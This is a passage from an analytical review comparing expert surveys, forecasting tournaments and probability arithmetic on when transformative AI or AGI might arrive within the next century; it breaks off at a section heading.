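# The probability of transformative AI within the next century: expert estimates and scenario arguments compared

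## What is being forecast, and how a probability over a century is stated

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Estimates of how likely it is within the next hundred years come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions, data on earlier economic transitions, models of computing power, and written scenarios. Funders and government planners use these estimates to decide how much to prepare and how soon. The estimates differ widely, partly because people disagree about the technology, but a good part of the difference arises because they use the same term for different events and consider different periods.

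### Transformative AI and its neighbours

The usual definition goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the coming of farming or of industry. Since this leaves a lot to the reader's judgement, he added a longer version, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits any of three descriptions:

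- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

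Neither version strictly implies the other. Machines able to do most paid work would meet the longer version even if law or habit kept them out of the workplace, but the short version requires the world to change.

Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI took it to mean a far smaller change, something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. Its note charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These shifted much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. An AI that mattered about as much as the personal computer would therefore fall well short of the definition.

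In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used HLMI for a much weaker target, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

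Even specialists misuse these labels. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that unclear definitions cause false disagreements. Yet they attribute the weaker HLMI wording to the AI Impacts survey in one passage, and in another they write that FAOL requires economic deployment, which the survey instructions excluded.

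Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly human-level ability across most cognitive work, but it has no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a stricter standard, which compares AI with professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation and caps its running cost. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the AGI question on the forecasting platform Metaculus is both too strict and too loose, because it includes robotic skills that a remote worker never needs but omits long-running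 projects and new scientific insight.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the terms HLMI and AGI both direct attention to systems that are human-like or very general. The separate term "transformative AI" is useful because a system can transform an economy without being either. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but remains worse than people at many other tasks. He thought that anything meeting the definitions of AGI or of the older, weaker HLMI would probably count as transformative, but that transformative AI might well arrive without either.

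### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often treat as one. A capability exists once some AI system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states measurably change on a large scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities, while economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

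The gaps between these events may be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the same delay applies to AI, because software spreads through networks that already exist (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and because a sufficiently capable system might help organise its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how fast people try a new tool, and the delay in the factories came after adoption had begun.

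In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. He gives even odds to AGI by 2034 and even odds to a gap of less than ten years. Medians do not simply add up, but together the two estimates suggest that AI will be doing half of these jobs somewhere around the mid-2040s, about a decade after the AGI date that headlines would probably report.

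This confusion arose in a September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, and 62.7% on the version of the test that treats all developers' models alike. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, replied that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, since the real world is not a closed set of puzzles. Both sides were arguing about whether a capability exists. Even if Brockman is right, transformative AI in Karnofsky's short sense has not arrived, because no transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has taken place.

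Open Philanthropy adds another date, the point at which later change becomes more or less inevitable. By 1810, for example, the industrial revolution may already have been certain to transform the world, although most of its effects were still to come. The foundation meant this point when it discussed AI's impact over the next few decades. This date suits a funder, who wants to act before the outcome is settled, but it is awkward for a forecaster because nobody can observe it when it passes.

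Whether AGI would transform society at all is a question of its own. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) sets "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development must have a profound effect on society, against "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations, and traces the quarrel to different readings of the history of technology more than to the machines. A forecast of AGI therefore needs two further judgements before it becomes a forecast of transformative AI. Writing A for the arrival of AGI and T for transformation,

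P(T) = P(A) × P(T given A) + P(not A) × P(T given not A).

In an invented example, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving, and the chance of transformation is 70% if it arrives and 10% if it does not. The overall probability of transformation is then 56% + 2% = 58%. Someone who agrees about the technology but thinks AGI would have only a 30% chance of transforming society gets 24% + 2% = 26%.

### From yearly chances to a century

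Forecasters usually give a cumulative probability, the chance that an event has happened by the end of a given year. A survey can ask how likely the event is by a certain year, or by what year it reaches a certain probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents each kind of question, took three pairs of year and probability from each person, and fitted a smooth curve through them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve choices by the analyst, so a published curve reflects those choices as well as the respondents' opinions.

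A cumulative probability hides its own timing, and for that the hazard rate is more useful: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The cumulative probability is whatever remains:

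P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the chance of the event is a constant 1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The total is less than 100% because each year's 1% applies only if the event hasn't already happened. Conversely, a probability P over T years corresponds to a constant annual probability h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For example, a forecast of 80% by the end of 2100, counted from the end of 2026, covers 74 years and corresponds to 1 − 0.2^(1/74), or about 2.2% a year.

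| Constant chance per year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2.2% | 20% | 43% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The probability of transformative AI depends on both the yearly hazard rate and the length of the forecast window. "The next hundred years" ends 26 years after "this century", so a constant hazard rate that gives 80% by 2100 gives about 89% by 2126. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, with moderate confidence, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. At a constant hazard rate, 10% over 20 years becomes 41% over a hundred, and 1% becomes about 5%.

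The hazard rate can also vary from year to year, in which case the chance of reaching a given date without transformative AI is the product of the chances for each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, quotes Karnofsky's later estimates in a 2023 review. They were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If the first figure is exactly 10%, these imply roughly 0.7% a year up to 2036, 2.4% a year from then until 2060, and 1% a year for the rest of the century. The lower rate after 2060 is reasonable because, if transformative AI has not arrived by then, the most likely explanation is that the problem is harder than it had seemed.

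Some forecasts give both the probability that an event happens before a cut-off and a conditional median, which is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, assuming it happens before the cut-off. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AGI in this way, with 2100 as the cut-off. Quoting the year without the probability can badly mislead. A newspaper could report that someone who answers 40% and 2050 expects AGI in 2050, when that person gives it a 20% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance of not happening by 2100.

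A probability may also depend on other assumptions. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers leave out any chance they saw of a great war or a collapse in research.

Because small yearly chances accumulate, most published estimates for the century are substantial. Epoch AI compared ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI, and seven of them gave more than even odds by 2100. The lowest gave 15%. The forecasts are a few years old and do not all use the same definition, but no plausible correction for either would make the typical figure tiny. Forecasts give lower probabilities for early dates, and the same ten ranged from 1% to 29% for 2030. People who expect AI soon also give a low probability to its not arriving this century. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast in the review left 3%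 for everything after 2100. Extreme consequences such as human extinction also get low probabilities, because further things must go wrong after the technology arrives, and each added condition lowers the overall probability.

### Judgements and arguments

A forecaster can state a probability as a judgement or derive it by argument from stated premises. In the second case, a reader who disagrees with the number can look for the premise to reject. Epoch AI makes this distinction when it sorts its ten forecasts into "judgment-based" and "model-based".

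Karnofsky complained that survey respondents mostly answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. For his own estimate, he gave more weight to long technical discussions with three AI researchers. He also admitted that the estimate rested on many undocumented conversations he could not share, so however careful his reasoning was, readers have to treat his 10% as a judgement and consider how reliable his judgement is.

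Arguments also depend on judgement. One model in Epoch AI's review estimates when engineers could run a full simulation of a human brain. It forecasts separately when there will be enough computing power, enough money, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience, and takes the latest of the four dates. Unlike a bare number, the model lets readers see which assumptions they might dispute. The author chose the spread of dates for each requirement partly by his own sense of what was likely, and the result changes a good deal with those choices. He also treated the four as independent, although better scanning would surely help neuroscience.

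The estimates come from five kinds of evidence. Surveys collect judgements from AI researchers, who know the technology but have seldom practised forecasting. Tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms also collect judgements, many from people whose accuracy on earlier questions is on record. Base-rate estimates start from how often comparable things have happened, such as inventions that researchers pursued for decades or sudden changes in economic growth, and rely very little on opinions about current AI. Models of computing power and capability trends estimate what a transformative system would require and extrapolate current trends to that point. Scenario arguments set out the steps that would lead to transformative AI or block it, sometimes with a probability for each step.

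## Surveys of AI researchers

AI experts have answered surveys about human-level machines since at least 2009. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey that reviews still cite. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates are similar to the newest ones, but Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions. The later AI Impacts surveys use a more demanding definition, so the same date in those surveys is a much bolder forecast.

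Small changes in wording make surveys by different teams hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 but rewrote many of the earlier questions, including the definition of HLMI. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the surveys before and after it.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, with nearly identical questions. It writes to every author it can reach who has recently published in certain venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023, the surveys also covered the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Widening the pool changed the results little, since Grace and colleagues found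 similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% by | FAOL, 50% by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2022 date for HLMI was 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and later changes to the code and the data cleaning moved it by a year.)

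The 2024 survey is the latest. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio dates the results to September 2026, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* was already online by 7 August. In it, AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, because its own 2023 round was much larger.

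The answers were more than 18 months old on either publication date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer but small poll, in which the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. This is a much less demanding standard than HLMI, so the poll cannot be used to extend the series.

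The high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question asked about every task and the full automation of labor (FAOL) question about every occupation, but they shared most of their instructions. Both asked respondents to consider feasibility and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. Only the HLMI question asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

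The forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, counted from the date of each survey, was 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Most of the first drop reflects the six years between surveys. The drop between 2022 and 2023 was a real change of opinion, which followed the launch of ChatGPT and a year of fast progress. Grace and colleagues found that chance alone would very rarely produce a shift that large among respondents who gave a year for each probability (p = .0001).

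### From three answers to a group forecast

AI Impacts splits its sample at random. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. This is the "fixed-probabilities" format. The other half see three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI) and give a probability for each, which is the "fixed-years" format. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout the survey.

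Suppose that a respondent in the first half answers 5, 20 and 50 years. These were in fact the median answers about HLMI in 2023, as Adamczewski tabulated them. Three points are not enough to compare this person with someone who gave probabilities for other dates, so the analysts turn them into a complete curve. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which allows for a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine a particular curve, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the event happens within t years is

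F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = t,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The analysts choose k and θ to make the squared errors at the three points as small as possible:

[F(5) − 0.1]² + [F(20) − 0.5]² + [F(50) − 0.9]²

A curve with k = 1.5 and θ of about 17 years gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years, very close to this respondent's answers.

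The group forecast for a given year is the plain average of everyone's probability for that year:

G(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the average probability they gave for its arrival reached 50% in 2047. This average does not show how many of them expected HLMI by 2047 or which year a typical researcher would have named, because it would also be 50% if half were certain that HLMI would arrive by then and half were certain that it would not.

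The format of the question had a large effect on the forecasts. Respondents who gave years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found an effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published date falls in between. Both figures are shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years, so the shift toward earlier dates since then does not depend on which format is more accurate.

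Question format also affects answers about more ordinary subjects. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do the whole job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043. Adamczewski shows that in the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for the same 50% chance. Respondents were assigned a format at random, so theories about AI can't explain the difference. People may treat the dates in the question as a hint about what range is reasonable, or they may avoid high probabilities when they have to write them down themselves.

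Adamczewski's reanalysis examines how survey answers are turned into forecasts. He first criticises the use of gamma curves to fit each respondent's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and usually cannot pass through three points, and minimising squared errors sometimes makes it match two of them and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer. Although the gamma curves had distorted individual views, replacing them barely changed the group forecast.

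He also made two changes that matter much more. He took the median of the individual probabilities for each year instead of the mean that Grace and colleagues had used, and he merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

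(The FAOL date in the middle column comes from Adamczewski's own rerun of the older method and is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 results from averaging the answers with a mean. A minority of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance for centuries, and the mean cannot reach 80% until some of their probabilities rise. The median ignores how extreme the minority's answers are, so it rises later than the mean at first and then overtakes it. Researchers have not agreed on the best rule for averaging forecasts, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement here. His 2073 should therefore count as another defensible summary of the same answers, and it does not show that 2047 was an error.

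His other proposal, to publish the range of opinion next to the average, is harder to dispute. The middle half of respondents gave automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. For FAOL alone, he found that the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. An average close to 50% for 2100 therefore reflects the view of relatively few respondents.

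### Every task or every occupation

In the published 2023 figures, HLMI has close to an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, while FAOL has a little less than 50%. Logically, FAOL should come first, or at least at nearly the same time, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, since AI Impacts asked some about HLMI and others (774 people in 2023) about FAOL. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views about AI, and the gap must come from something in the questions.

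Grace and colleagues say they do not know what it is. They mention several possibilities, and these are not equally convincing.

The missing assumption about science is the easiest to check. Respondents who dated FAOL may have allowed for a war or some other collapse, which the HLMI question told people to leave out. The HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, when the FAOL forecast is still below 20%. For disruption alone to produce that difference, respondents would have had to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster that stops automation within 24 years, because 50% × 40% is 20%. That would be very pessimistic, so the missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

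Some respondents may have read FAOL as a question about jobs that machines have taken over, despite the instruction to think of feasibility. Sarma and colleagues, though careful readers, made this mistake. Others may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations and mostly mental work when thinking about tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest both possibilities based on testing the questions with people who thought aloud as they took the survey.

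The earlier questions could also matter. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an existing occupation likely to be among the last to go. The occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and by healthcare. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally give a late date for "all occupations", while someone answering the HLMI question has had no such prompt and may think of a fairly typical task. This seems the most persuasive of the explanations, although nobody has tested it. If it is right, the FAOL answers are closer to what both definitions literally require.

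An experiment could help distinguish between these explanations, for example by showing the list of occupations to a random half of the respondents asked when FAOL will arrive. AI Impacts has instead kept its questions almost unchanged to measure how opinion changes over time. Portfolio reports that the survey team still could not explain why the gap is so large after the 2024 round.

Answers to another question in the 2023 survey weakly support the earlier dates. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continues at the same pace, the median projection reaches human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The support is weak because machines can do everything only once the slowest area reaches human level, and the median does not show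 when that area will get there.

AI Impacts has tended to put HLMI first. In its post on the 2022 results, it conceded that leaving out the FAOL answers biased the headline date, and Adamczewski found that other writers report the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date. Readers who have seen only "2047" have missed the later FAOL estimate.

The disagreement looks smaller over the next hundred years than it does in 2100. The 2023 survey's date for FAOL, 2116, is within a century of 2026, and the 2024 survey moved it to 2098. So on either question, the average researcher now gives better than even odds that full automation will be feasible within a hundred years. Read literally, both dates are later than the date when AI becomes able to transform the world, since that could happen before machines master every task or job.

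The surveys also ask about part of the step from ability to transformation. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be after thirty years. The 2023 forecast gives HLMI roughly a 75% chance of arriving by 2096. Allowing thirty years after that, the chance of a dramatic speed-up by 2126 is about 75% × 80%, or 60%. Using the FAOL dates instead lowers the first figure to around 45% and the product to 36%. These products are rough, since they mix answers from different people and leave out any transformation that happens without full automation. Even so, the unexplained effect of asking about FAOL rather than HLMI can change the estimate for the century by more than twenty percentage points.

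### When particular tasks become feasible

Most respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do specific tasks, which served as smaller milestones. The 2023 survey included 39 of these tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in under a year if it chose to. Each person gave estimates for four tasks, so every task received about 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues combined these in the same way as the answers about HLMI.

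Respondents gave all but six tasks at least even odds of being feasible for AI within ten years. They expected AI to be able to build a complete payment-processing website by 2028. They thought it would be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 19 before it could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. Their longest estimate, 27 years, was for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as those that carry a Millennium Prize.

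Responses again varied widely around each average. Even for a job as familiar as retail salesperson, which was one of the occupations and not one of the 39 tasks, a quarter of the researchers who gave a probability for 2043 put it at 30% or lower, and a quarter put it at 90% or higher.

The milestone forecasts do not fit well with the larger forecasts. Respondents expected machines to solve a famous open problem in about 2050, three years after the date for HLMI, by which machines should do everything better than human workers. One could reply that solving such problems is not part of anyone's ordinary job, but the changes between surveys also suggest that the forecasts are inconsistent. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks common to both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Compared with 2016, the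 dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic, since a task already expected within ten years cannot move thirteen years closer. Even so, little of the shift in the HLMI date comes from researchers expecting the listed tasks much sooner than before. The survey answers are consistent with two explanations. Researchers may have concluded from ChatGPT that one system could soon do many things at once, which would be a good reason to expect HLMI earlier without changing their estimates for single tasks. Or they may have been caught up in the excitement of that year.

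### Who answers, and how much thought they have given it

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and only 10% replied in 2024. If those who didn't respond think differently, the published averages could be far off. For example, if the 15% who answered gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the other 85% would have given it 30%, the average for everyone contacted would be 33%.

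Katja Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, noting that the response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but only about 10% is expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A similar recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. These comparisons rebut the charge of carelessness, but a sample with an ordinary response rate can still be biased.

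AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection among respondents. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily choose to take part because of a particular worry or enthusiasm. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Few respondents dropped out partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

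AI Impacts also looked up many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the general rate, but they make up only about a tenth of the field, so their underrepresentation cannot shift the average much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the general rate. They also expected HLMI sooner, by 11 years in the 2023 survey, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall forecast slightly earlier.

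These comparisons use only public information about researchers, but AI Impacts has one good test of whether researchers' opinions affected who responded. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, and only about 10% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is strong evidence that the survey's most famous number didn't result from worried people being more likely to respond. It doesn't show whether people who expect HLMI soon were more likely to respond, because the question was about the size of a risk rather than a date.

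The same figures also cast doubt on the respondents' expertise. If nine in ten have no particular interest in the subject, most of the forecasts come from people who formed a view on the spot, in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. The large effect of the question format is consistent with this. Grace largely accepts the criticism. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks they call for more careful study, not action on the exact numbers. But she argues that governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

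Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's framing of its question about human extinction and linked the preoccupation with such scenarios to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. This criticism has little bearing on the survey's forecast dates, which come from separate questions about what machines will be able to do.

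The hardest bias to deal with is that people who think AI will go far are more likely to make a career of it, which would make the forecast dates too early. Sarma and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In recent years, a second bias has probably pushed the dates later. The leading AI companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey under-represents these companies' staff.

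That absence could matter, because company researchers and academics seem to think differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth. With only 25 interviews, the finding is tentative. It also does not settle who is right, since company staff have seen the newest systems but have a financial and reputational stake in them. Adding more AI researchers to the sample would correct the second bias but not the first. Measuring how much a career in AI affects the forecasts requires putting the same questions to people outside the field.

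## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people both inside and outside the field of AI to answer questions about it, first in a tournament in 2022 and then in a regular panel that began in June 2025. Both include superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier contests. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

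That record covers fairly short-range questions about world affairs, and nobody has a record on questions that take 75 years to resolve. The evidence on AI is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the latest 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had.

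### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and related subjects from June to October 2022. According to its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, questions would cover three spans (under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more), and teams would combine superforecasters with specialists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines forecasts with the institute, describes four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share useful knowledge.

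The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much over four months. Their paper is about threats to humanity, not the date of AGI, but Hadshar notes that the two groups disagreed most on AI-related questions.

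The teams' written summaries suggest why the arguments failed to persuade. One team attributed its disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive to different readings of history. Some members extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked the difficulties. Teams also disagreed about whether larger models and more computing power would be enough for AGI or a new breakthrough was needed. Nothing likely to happen between June and October could settle either disagreement, and forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in that time.

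The organisers chose an odd resolution rule for AGI. Participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had run the early survey of experts with Müller, would have affirmed by a given year that AGI exists. Using a named judge avoids a long argument over definitions but adds uncertainty about one man's standards. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so for that date participants had to forecast a hypothetical judgement. The median answers were as follows.

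| AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 answers) | All experts (12–15 answers) | AI experts only (5 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

These samples are very small. With 12 respondents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, which covers most of the group. The five AI experts are too few to support any conclusion about their profession.

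Superforecasters and experts differ mostly about the years before 2050. Between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' figures imply a hazard rate of about 1.1% a year and the experts' figures 2.8%. After 2050, the rates are 2.3% and 2.5%. A second question in the tournament replaced Bostrom's judgment with a list of tests. A single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try hard to tell it from a human), answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060 and the median expert in 2046, so the groups again differed by more than a decade.

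Forecasts were much lower when the institute worded the AGI question differently. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 59 experts completed a follow-up survey that offered no reward for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that caused an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. The tournament had no question for 2070, but interpolating between its 2050 and 2100 figures, assuming a constant hazard rate, gives about 50% for superforecasters and 67% for experts.

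The stricter definition must explain part of this drop. A change in who answered may also have contributed, because most of the 78 superforecasters had not forecast AGI in the tournament, and the thirty or so who had may have been more interested in AI. ChatGPT launched during the follow-up survey, but its launch is very unlikely to have lowered the estimates.

Answers to two other questions in the follow-up survey contradict each other. The institute defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world economy in one year is more than 15% larger than in any earlier year, and asked for its probability by 2070. It also asked, without using the term, for the probability of such a jump by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date should get at least as high a probability. Every group gave it a lower one: 3% for 2100 against 3.8% for 2070 among superforecasters,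 10% against 16% among all experts, and 5% against 15% among AI experts. In each group, the same number of people answered both questions. Some of them must have responded more to the words "transformative AI" than to the definition printed with them.

Hadshar also quotes January 2023 forecasts by Samotsvety, another group of practised forecasters, who gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Samotsvety used a different definition, based on an adversarial Turing test, and wrote after ChatGPT had appeared, but neither difference easily explains the gap between their 31% and the superforecasters' 1%. Forecasters with good records on other questions can evidently disagree widely about the next decade, though these two groups are only six points apart for 2100.

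The forecasters read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Tournament teams cited Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey, Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra as reasons to expect AGI sooner, and one team argued for deferring to people who had already researched the question extensively.

### Rewarding forecasts about the distant future

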